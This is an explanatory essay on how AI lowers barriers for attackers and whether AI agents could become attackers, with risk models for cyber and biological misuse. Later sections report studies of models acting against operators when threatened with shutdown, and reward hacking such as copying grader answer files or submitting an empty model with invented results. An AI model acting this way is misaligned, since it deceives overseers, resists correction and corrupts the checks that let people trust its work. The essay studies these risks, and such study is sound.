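# AI as a help to attackers and as a possible attacker in its own right

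## What a threat actor is and how a technology lowers barriers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of digital technology to build systems that do work that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, reading a medical scan or writing a program. Some of this work is harmful. A system that finds flaws in software so that a company can repair them can also find them for a thief, and a system that explains how a virus spreads can explain it to someone who wants to spread one.

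Two claims about danger follow from this. The first is that AI lets more people do serious harm and lets existing attackers do more of it. The second is that AI systems can themselves become the source of an attack as they act with less supervision. The claims need different evidence, and both use terms from economics, computer security and AI research.

### Why a general-purpose technology is hard to reserve for good uses

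In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a general-purpose technology as one that spreads to most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes further inventions easier. Electricity is the usual example. Factories and homes both adopted it, generators and motors improved for decades, and it made the refrigerator and the radio possible.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) credits AI with all three marks. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, finds early evidence that AI that produces text and images appears to have them. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, call the effect on labour productivity uncertain. But attackers don't need AI to raise national output, and the three marks matter for security because each makes a technology harder to keep from them.

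Because AI is widely used, most people who ask for something that looks dangerous have an ordinary reason. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out that removing virology from a model may hinder a bioterrorist but will also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, meaning that a restriction can prevent more good use than bad. Their example of a filter that blocks too much is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which at the time refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Because AI keeps improving, a judgement about what a model can do goes out of date. And because people keep inventing new uses for it, no developer can list the harmful ones in advance.

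Writers often call AI "dual-use". *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that the term has conflicting definitions, sometimes meaning that a thing has both commercial and military applications and sometimes that people can use it for good or ill. The second sense matters here, and it is very broad. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is".

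Developers use measures called safeguards to try to block harmful uses of a model while allowing legitimate ones. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and limit who gets access. Safeguards work best while the developer runs the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's output, so anyone can run it and remove the safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could do this by deleting a few lines of code.

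### Threat actors and threat sources

A threat actor is a person, group or state that deliberately causes or tries to cause harm. Security analysts commonly assess threat actors by their intent (what they want), capability (their expertise, money and tools) and opportunity (an opening, such as a stolen password or a server with an unfixed flaw). An engineer who holds every password but means no harm lacks intent, and so is not a threat actor. A teenager who wants to shut down a bank but has no idea how is a weak threat actor, because the teenager lacks capability.

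Official guides break threats down slightly differently. The UK Home Office's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) uses intent and capability. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates adversaries by capability, intent and targeting, meaning how far they have singled out a particular victim. It counts opportunity as part of capability. Its five-step capability scale runs from an adversary with very limited resources, expertise and opportunities for even one successful attack to one that creates its own opportunities and keeps up many coordinated attacks. In these terms, the first claim about AI is that it moves people up the capability scale without changing their intentions.

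A threat source is whatever a harmful event originates from, with or without intent. NIST lists four types:

- adversarial sources, which are individuals (outsiders or insiders), groups, organisations such as competitors and suppliers, and nation-states;
- accidental sources, which are users and administrators who make mistakes in their everyday work;
- structural sources, which are equipment, environmental controls or software that fail through ageing, exhausted resources or conditions beyond those they were built for;
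- environmental sources, which are disasters such as fires and floods, and failures of outside infrastructure such as the power grid.

Different types of threat source can cause the same event. A server may go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, a careless one, a hardware fault or a power cut. The type of source determines how an analyst estimates the risk. For accidents and breakdowns, NIST recommends using historical evidence and other data. For adversaries, it recommends looking at intent, capability and targeting, because adversaries respond to defences. They may wait, pick an easier target, add resources or change method, which NIST calls "threat shifting".

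An AI system that attacks a network without anyone ordering it to does not fit this list well. The list includes software only as something that can fail, and its adversarial entries are all people or groups of people. Such a system is clearly a threat source, but whether it can also be a threat actor depends on whether a machine can have intent in the relevant sense, which researchers dispute.

### Barriers to entry and uplift

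Many more people want to do harm than manage it. A barrier to entry is anything that keeps a willing person from carrying out an attack. There are several kinds:

- Knowledge. A poisoner has to know which substance will work and how to make it.
- Skill. Someone who has read how a break-in works may still be unable to write the program that does it.
- Labour. In spear phishing, a fraud by messages tailored to one victim, the attacker must choose a victim worth the trouble, study that person's contacts and write something believable.
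- Money. Attack from the air was too expensive for most armed groups until cheap hobby drones let Islamic State try it.
- Materials. A newly designed toxin harms nobody until someone obtains the ingredients and produces it.
- Accomplices. A propaganda campaign written by hand needs a staff, and any member of it may refuse or talk.
- The risk of being caught. An assassin with a handgun has to stand near the victim, while one who sends an autonomous weapon can be far away.

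AI lowers some of these barriers more than others. Systems that produce text and code can supply knowledge, some skill and a great deal of labour. Anderljung and Hazell noted that in 2023 OpenAI charged $0.002 for 750 words from one of its models, so the writing in a phishing campaign was already almost free. These systems do not supply chemicals, which export controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict more than information about them. An influence campaign likewise needs social media accounts that pass for real ones, however cheap the text is. When an attacker faces several barriers, removing one may change nothing until the others are removed too.

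The useful measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as the internet. A chatbot that recites a textbook may give an alarming answer, but it provides no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who have the AI model and a baseline. It applies similar reasoning to the release of a model, whose "marginal risk" is the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, referred to "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Whether a model lowers that barrier substantially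 has to be measured, and can't be determined from a list of the information it contains.

### Three predictions from 2018

Brundage and colleagues made the best-known attempt to predict in general terms how AI would affect security. Their work began with a 2017 workshop in Oxford, and they reasoned from properties of AI systems, with little data on attacks. They predicted three changes.

AI would expand existing threats. An AI system is efficient if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Efficiency lets more people carry out an attack, and scalability lets those who already could do so more often. Together, they make it worthwhile to attack people who previously weren't worth the effort. This is an argument about the economics of attack, and its premises are open to challenge. Attackers might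 also become more willing to act. Military drone operators, who still see their targets on a screen, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, but an attacker who sees nothing and expects to stay anonymous may hesitate less.

New threats would appear for two reasons. First, AI can do things that people cannot, such as convincingly imitating a stranger's voice or steering every drone in a large swarm at once. Second, defenders who adopt AI become exposed to its weaknesses. For example, changing a few pixels in the image of a stop sign may cause a self-driving car to misidentify the sign, even though a driver could not see the change.

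Brundage and colleagues expected the typical character of threats to change, with attacks becoming more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. The first two changes would come from easing a trade-off that attackers have always faced between how well an attack works and how many people it reaches. Generic phishing takes little effort per message but nearly always fails, so it is only worthwhile in bulk. Spear phishing works better but takes too much research and writing to do in bulk. If software does that work, an attacker can send tailored messages to many people.

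Brundage and colleagues predicted that all of this would happen unless adequate defences appeared. A program that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner, and they left open who would gain more in the long run. They looked about five years ahead, so their predictions can now be checked against events, but each must be checked separately. A single fraud with a cloned voice is enough to confirm that a new kind of attack exists, but it is not evidence that the number of attackers has grown. The 2018 analysis also covered only people and organisations that use AI, or tamper with it, to harm others. It excluded unintended harm from AI, which a neighbouring field studies, so it has little bearing on the second claim.

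### Four roles of AI in an attack

How much a person still decides and does varies a great deal between attacks that involve AI. Four roles cover the range.

1. Adviser. The system answers questions and the person does everything else. A would-be poisoner asks why a reaction failed.
2. Tool for single steps. The system produces something the attacker then uses, for instance a fraudulent message, or a zero-day, which is a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker knows of it or has a fix.
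3. Delegate. A person orders the operation and an AI agent runs it. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Told to steal a firm's customer records, it looks for a way in, tries it, and tries another if that fails.
4. Source. Nobody ordered an attack. An agent is busy with some other task, perhaps in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program under test away from other systems. It gets out and breaks into a computer that belongs to someone else.

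An attacker who uses AI in any of the first three roles is engaged in misuse, which is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. The fourth role falls largely under misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something that its developer or operator did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes the two by whether the adversary is the user (misuse) or the AI itself (misalignment). It counts harm as misalignment only if the system "knowingly", in a very broad sense, acts against the developer's intent, and it classifies harm that a system causes without realising it as a mistake. An attack that nobody ordered could be either misalignment or a mistake, and its victim may be unable to tell which. It is therefore safer to define the fourth role by the absence of a human order and leave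 open what, if anything, the system knew.

Real cases can involve both misuse and an attack that nobody ordered. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its parameters. Conversely, a criminal might send an agent to attack one company and find that it also attacked a second on the way. Only the first break-in would be misuse, because the criminal didn't order the second.

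Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system cannot promptly stop or correct it, whether or not they told it to attack. A criminal who sends an agent to attack and can no longer call it back has lost control, while an operator whose agent attacks without instructions but is shut down within a minute has not. Bengio and colleagues define a "loss of control scenario" more strictly, as one in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

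The first claim, about more harm from more people, concerns the adviser, the tool and the delegate. The second concerns the source.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about either claim tends to arrive late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while knowledge of their risks builds up slowly, so governments may act too early on poor information or too late on good information. They also report that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Whether such use occurs is a separate question from how common or severe it is, and much disagreement about AI and security comes from using evidence that fits one question to settle another.

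| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | If an attack becomes cheaper or easier, who should attack more, and on what assumptions? | Mainly the first |
| Experiments with people | Do people do better at a harmful task with AI than without it, or fall for AI-made deception more often? | First |
| Tests of what AI systems can do | Which steps of an attack can a system complete under set conditions? | Both |
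| Tests of whether AI systems act outside their instructions | Does a system ever take harmful steps that nobody asked for, and what prompts it? | Second |
| Case reports | Has someone used AI in a real attack, and in which role? | First |
| Statistics | Are attacks and losses rising or falling? | Mainly the first |
| Incidents | Has an AI system attacked an outsider without an order, and how did it happen? | Second |
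| Expert forecasts | What do informed people expect, and how widely do they differ? | Both |

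## The argument that cheaper capability produces more attacks

The claim that AI will lead to more attacks began as an argument about cost. Writing that argument out in stages is the easiest way to see where it can fail.

### The chain of stages

Someone who wants to do harm has to get through several stages first. They need the skill, they need to obtain the materials without getting caught, and the attack itself has to work. The expected harm in a year is the product of five numbers:

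*people with intent × share who have the skill × share of those who get the materials and escape detection × share of those who succeed × harm per success*

"Materials" can mean chemicals, stolen passwords or bank accounts in false names. Each share is a share of the people who got through the previous stage, so the shares can be multiplied even if people who are good at one stage tend to be good at the next.

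Suppose 10,000 people are willing to carry out some attack. Only 1% have the skill, 10% of those get through the next stage, and half of those succeed, which gives 5 attacks. AI then raises the skilled share to 4%, adding 300 newcomers to the 100 people who already had the skill.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI, if newcomers do as well as the others | With AI, if newcomers mostly fail later |
|---|---|---|---|
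| Willing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Have the skill | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Get the materials and escape detection | 10 | 40 | 13 |
| Succeed | 5 | 20 | 5.3 |

In the last column, only 1% of the newcomers (3 people) get through the materials stage, and a tenth of these succeed. This adds 0.3 attacks a year, or about one every three years. The same rise in skill therefore quadruples the number of attacks in one case and adds 6% in the other, depending on what the newcomers still lack.

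A difficult stage does not by itself cancel an improvement at another stage. In the example, nine in ten skilled people fail at the materials stage, but if the number of skilled people quadruples and the newcomers face the same odds, the number of attacks also quadruples. The gain disappears only if the newcomers do worse than the people who were already skilled. That is often likely, because someone who spent years learning a trade has usually also acquired contacts, equipment and a plausible reason for buying supplies.

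Attackers can get through some stages of an attack in more than one way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who can enter a network either by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw. If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting the flaw works 20% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time, because both fail 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). AI that improves either route makes this stage easier, and the defender must guard against both routes.

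The argument is most worrying where few people have both the skill and the intent to attack. *Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises a case made by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap, and that AI could give the second group the skills of the first. How much danger this adds depends on whom AI helps, so a single uplift figure for all attackers would hide the differences between them. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people acting alone gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and still lack expertise and the ability to do the physical work. Organised groups can more easily turn the same information into an attack because they can pool skills and equipment. Insiders are a separate problem because they can bypass checks that would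 stop a stranger. States gain least relative to what they could already do, although a small improvement may matter more in the hands of specialists with advanced laboratories.

### More attacks from people who are already able

AI can also lead existing attackers to launch more attacks. An attack on many targets is profitable when the success rate times the gain from each victim exceeds the cost per target. For example, a fraud that works on 1% of the people it reaches and brings in $200 from each victim earns an average of $2 per target. If researching and writing to each person costs $5 in labour, the fraudster loses $3 per target and gives up. If software does the same work for $0.05, the fraudster makes $1.95 per target.

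With $1,000 to spend, the fraudster could previously reach 200 people and take a total of $400 from two victims. At the lower cost, the fraudster can spend the same amount to reach 20,000 people and take a total of $40,000 from 200 victims, without any new skill or new wish to do harm.

The lower cost also makes more people worth attacking. At a 1% hit rate, an attacker who spends $5 a target needs more than $500 from each victim to make a profit, but one who spends $0.05 needs only more than $5. Brundage and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that AI would expose people who were previously not worth the effort. The lower cost also makes some defences less useful. If each victim yields $200, a filter that stops nine messages in ten cuts the hit rate to 0.1% and average earnings to $0.20 a target, which is still four times the $0.05 cost.

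Writing to people is only part of a fraud. Someone also has to move the money and keep ahead of the police, and potential victims become more careful as the same trick spreads. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor to the change in risk for any of them. The reasons included a greater chance of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. Their estimates have weaknesses, but it is sensible to conclude that cheap labour increases the number of attacks only until the attacker runs short of something else.

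### Scarce skills, rare intent and old information

The main objection to the chain argument is that information was never the hard part. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people learn by practice or by working beside someone who has it. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages and conclude that language models help mainly with planning and part of production. The other stages depend on physical work and tacit knowledge. Because every stage has to succeed, even a lot of help with planning may do little to change the outcome.

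Most people who start work on a biological weapon would probably also give up within months. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how long a would-be attacker keeps trying, based on past terrorist plots, a survey of experts, and data on diets and gym memberships. Of those who work on a biological weapon for a month, about 32% would carry on to three months, 16% to six, 8% to a year and 4% to two years. Many have easier options, such as explosives. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times with biological agents like anthrax and then made the nerve gas sarin instead. AI would therefore add many attackers only if it helped the novices who now give up after three to six months, not just the most determined ones.

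One reply is that AI may also get better at the scarce stages. It can already help people work out why an experiment failed, and Righetti considers future systems that watch through a camera and correct someone's technique. The effects also multiply, so if AI doubles the success rate at two stages, it quadruples the number of attacks. Many of the experts whom Righetti interviewed compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, since each lets some attempts through and removing one doesn't guarantee success. It is therefore useful to measure how much AI helps at the hardest stages. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a way to do this for cyberattacks, which is to find the critical steps and then measure how far AI reduces their cost.

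The objection is also much weaker for ordinary cybercrime, because the things a fraudster needs, such as bank accounts in false names, are easier to get than a laboratory.

Another objection is that hardly anyone wants to kill large numbers of people. Righetti's estimates support this. Among biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience who could make a dangerous virus, about 3 in 10 million would try to use one as a weapon in a given year. Among science and engineering graduates without a doctorate, the figure is about 3 in 100 million. But Righetti also estimates that about 20 million of these graduates have enough money to attempt such an attack, compared with about 150,000 of the biologists, so a tool that helps the graduates can matter despite their lower rate of intent. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes hold is 2.5 million deaths, so even if few such attacks are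 likely, a change in their probability matters. The objection does not apply to fraud and extortion, which many people are already willing to commit.

Sceptics also say that the information was already online. A forum post, *A Call for a Quantitative Report Card for AI Bioterrorism*, reports their argument that a terrorist could eventually do with Google Scholar anything that a chatbot makes possible. It adds that the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon carried out a biological attack decades before chatbots existed. The post responds by treating capability as a matter of how much time and effort a task takes, rather than as something a person either has or lacks. Righetti's figures on patience show why this can matter so much. A person who needs a year to find and understand the right papers will probably give up, while the same person with a good tutor might need three months. Experiments with people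 are needed to test whether chatbots are such good tutors.

### Defenders get the same tools

The argument so far leaves out defenders, who can also use AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) quotes international relations scholars, who define the offence-defence balance as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". A technology favours offence if it helps attackers more than defenders. In the chain, better defence lowers the share of attackers who escape detection, the share who succeed, or the harm from each success.

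Writers use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage, and the difficulty or efficiency of an attack, among others. These can move in opposite directions. If AI helps a thousand more people break in but also helps companies restore their systems within an hour, attacking becomes easier, but the damage may still fall.

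Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, expect attackers to have a natural advantage in many uses of AI. An attacker can exploit one existing weakness with little planning, while defenders have to cover many weaknesses, coordinate with each other and keep adapting. They add that the same system can favour offence in one field and defence in another.

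The balance between attackers and defenders can change as both sides invest more. AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe applied this idea to cybersecurity in 2019. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports that they found additional investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low, but not necessarily as investment grows.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, all equally easy to find, and an attacker and the program's owner search for them separately. The owner fixes every flaw they find, but the attacker needs only one that remains.

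- If each finds one flaw, the attacker gets in 90% of the time, because there is only one chance in ten that they found the same flaw.
- If each finds five, the attacker gets in 99.6% of the time, because two separate searches almost never turn up the same five.
- If each finds nine, the attacker's chance is back to 90%.
- If each finds all ten, there is no way in.

Better tools for both sides help the attacker at first and the system's owner later. The owner gains the advantage only after finding nearly all the flaws, so a long period in which AI finds many flaws but not most of them could be dangerous even if the eventual outcome is good.

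The example also assumes that the owner searches as hard as the attacker and fixes what the search finds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* questions whether real companies will do so. A firm that spends nothing on security gets no benefit from defensive AI, but AI still helps its attackers.

When owners do act, a single software fix works on every copy. A company can write a patch, test it and send it to millions of machines, sometimes within days. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* discusses related work by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them. But many devices never receive fixes, and old phones and industrial equipment can stay vulnerable for years.

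Nobody can patch a human body the way they patch software. A new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected into each person separately while the disease spreads. Institutions are slow to adapt for different reasons. A bank that identifies customers by voice cannot switch to another method until it has retrained its staff and given every customer a new way to prove who they are. A court that relies on recordings as evidence may need new rules.

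Better AI may not help defenders catch up with attackers in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very good system for predicting protein behaviour may be unable to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. So the reply that defenders get the same tools is strongest for well-maintained software and weak for diseases.

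*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* argues that finding ways to help defenders is more useful than asking which side has the advantage, since helping defenders is the goal in either case. This is reasonable advice for policy, but predicting the number of successful attacks still requires knowing which side has the advantage.

### Putting numbers on the chain

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to replace the invented figures in such chains with estimates. The most detailed attempt for cyberattacks is by Murray and colleagues, whose nine models range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is split into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

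They then make the estimates twice, once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with it. For the second round, they show experts a task from a standard test of AI hacking ability and ask how each number would change if attackers had a system that could solve it. The experts give a best guess and a plausible range. A computer then draws random values from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total harm.

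In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk, most of all for amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increase in all seven, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The risk fell in the other two models, which covered ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. Part of the reason given was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the method may also explain part of the fall, because the estimates with AI had narrower ranges than those without it, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers an average even when the best guess stays the same.

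Most of these numbers came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed estimated the effect of AI in only one risk model, which covers ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other risk models, the researchers had Claude play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

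The human estimates were not always careful either. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of their figure for attackers without it, apparently because they had overlooked the figure without AI. The models also leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers can bypass a system's safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they consider useful mainly for helping experts find precisely where they disagree.

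These estimates also go out of date quickly. When Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, the best result they used for Cybench, one of their two tests, was 55% of tasks solved. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as a measure because systems already solved about 93% of its tasks.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. About 73% of this comes from cheap mass attacks such as phishing and common malware. That fits the argument about scale but doesn't independently support it, because the researchers chose the inputs themselves and describe the dominance of cheap attacks as a modelling choice.

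The total depends heavily on a few of these choices. It is proportional to the estimated yearly harm from all cybercrime, which is set at $500 billion but could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the bottom of that range, the added harm would be about $14 billion. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from mass attacks, the original total would drop to $43 billion, and if it prevented all of it, $18 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues are confident only that the added harm would exceed $1 billion a year, a reference point they take from a Californian law on catastrophic risks from AI.

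They also show how much a disagreement over individual stages can change the overall estimate. In one of their chains, an attacker who is already inside a network has to spread to other machines and then get the data out. Raising the chance of spreading from 50% to 80%, and of getting the data out from 70% to 95%, raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from about 5% to 12%. Reasonable experts could easily differ by that much on each stage.

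There is less evidence for biological attacks, and researchers disagree about whether to give a numerical estimate at all. Righetti gives one for attacks by one to five people acting on their own who try to start an epidemic. The model assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan the attack, and that nobody takes new precautions.

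| | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who could make such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Plausible range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only about sevenfold, because most of the newcomers are not trained biologists and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try. Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. Their agreement with Righetti is some evidence that the model's assumptions are not eccentric, but they had seen the model before giving their estimates and had no more data on such attacks than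 anyone else has.

Anterola and colleagues apply the same kind of chain to biology but decline to give a figure. Existing tests of AI mostly cover the early stages, and researchers have no agreed way to test the later ones, where the potential harm is greatest. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives a verbal estimate instead. It divides the risk of catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, their rate of success and their severity, and grades each on the scale that British intelligence analysts use. When attackers use AI to plan, it judges an increase in attempts and in success "likely or probable" and an increase in severity a "realistic possibility", with moderate confidence. These verbal grades avoid false precision, but a government can't use them to work out whether a risk has doubled or risen tenfold.

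Righetti acknowledges which parts of the estimate are guesswork. The evidence is good for only two of the six factors: how many people have the education and money, and how many might die in an epidemic. It is poor for the share who could make the virus, the share who would try, and the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic. Uplift studies could improve the estimate of how many could make the virus, but not of how many would try. Righetti suggests that national security agencies may have the best data on how many would try.

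## When an AI system counts as a threat actor

An AI agent that breaks into a computer without being told to is a threat source, but it is a threat actor only if the attack is in some sense deliberate. Nobody can observe an agent's intent directly. Crime investigators have the same problem with human suspects, so they ask whether a suspect had the means, a motive and an opportunity.

### Means, motive and opportunity for software

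Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, apply this test to the models that AI companies run inside their own walls. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an organisation that tests AI systems, sorts its evidence under the same three headings. For software, they come to this:

- Means. The system can carry out the steps. To steal customer records, it must find a way in, get the data out and perhaps hide its traces.
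- Motive. The harmful act serves a goal that the system pursues or a tendency that it picked up in training. It needs no greed or hatred. Shah and colleagues count even a learned "instinctive" bias as misalignment.
- Opportunity. The system has access to something it could damage, and too little supervision to stop it in time.

Here, "goal" means only a result that the system's actions keep moving towards when circumstances change. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, so a goal alone doesn't make a machine dangerous.

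Delaney and colleagues expect that, as models improve, it will become harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the means to do harm. The argument that a model lacks the opportunity holds only while someone keeps testing the controls. They think safety will depend mostly on motive in the long run, which is the hardest of the three to measure, partly because models sometimes behave well only when they are being tested.

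Researchers disagree about whether an AI system must have a misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring to cause harm. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores models on each of the three and multiplies the scores, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. Across 13 models, the total correlated strongly (0.84) with how often each model did something harmful without being noticed in 400 simulated cases. But the researchers built those cases from the same three factors as the score, so the result is weak evidence about events outside a simulation.

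*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of threat and opportunity separately. The study drew on the "fraud triangle", the criminological theory that people commit fraud when they are under pressure, see an opening and can justify the act to themselves. The researchers gave ten models ordinary office work in 35 scenarios. While reading emails and files, a model might come across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opening, such as a chance to deceive its operator. The researchers then removed the threat, the opening or both. The table shows the share of runs in which each of four models took the harmful action.

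| Model | Threat and opening | Threat only | Opening only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

For most models, the rates in the two middle columns are not close to zero, so harm does not require both a threat and an opening. GPT-5.4 mini even misbehaved slightly more often without the threat. This is probably because a threat is only one source of motive. A model may have a tendency to misbehave from its training, in which case an opening is enough. Another model did the grading and sometimes mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far too large for grading errors to explain.

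### Motive from reward hacking

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score stands in for what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high score without doing the task. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts an early experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head so that it could not see the plants.

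Reward hacking can lead to an attack only if the score differs somewhere from the intended result, the system finds that difference, and the habit of exploiting it carries over to situations where the shortcut harms someone.

There is good evidence for the first two. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models long computing tasks that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. One task was to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 listed the task folder's contents, found a file of answers meant for the grading program, and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its work, saw that the script never opened the model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented results.

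The rate of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's basic design and early training but had much less reinforcement learning, cheated in 0.6% of runs. This suggests that reinforcement learning raised the rate, although the two models also differ in other parts of their later training. These percentages are specific to Thaman's tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, warns against pooling reward-hacking rates from different tests, because the rates depend on how easily a model can see the scoring code and on what counts as an exploit.

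The evidence for the third condition is thinner. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of o3-mini that learned to reward hack during training. As training continued, it also scored higher on tests for deception about its tools and sabotage of oversight, while a comparison model scored lower. So the habit can spread beyond the task where the model learned it. Breaking into a stranger's server is still a much bigger step than copying an answer file, but it becomes more likely if the answers are on that server and the agent has the skill to get in.

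### Motive from instrumental convergence

A motive that comes from reward hacking is narrow and disappears once the system has its score. Instrumental convergence is an argument that AI systems could have broader motives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Zhang and colleagues list five such goals: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, reasoning better, having better tools, and gaining resources such as data, computing power or influence.

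In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form. They defined the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of possible goals, and proved that for most goals, in many kinds of environment, the best course of action leads towards situations with more power. For example, suppose an agent has to choose between a door that leads to shutdown and a door that leads to a corridor with three rooms. If each of the four end points is given a random value, an agent that always chooses the most valuable one avoids shutdown 75% of the time, because three of the four are behind the second door. With 99 rooms, the figure is 99%.

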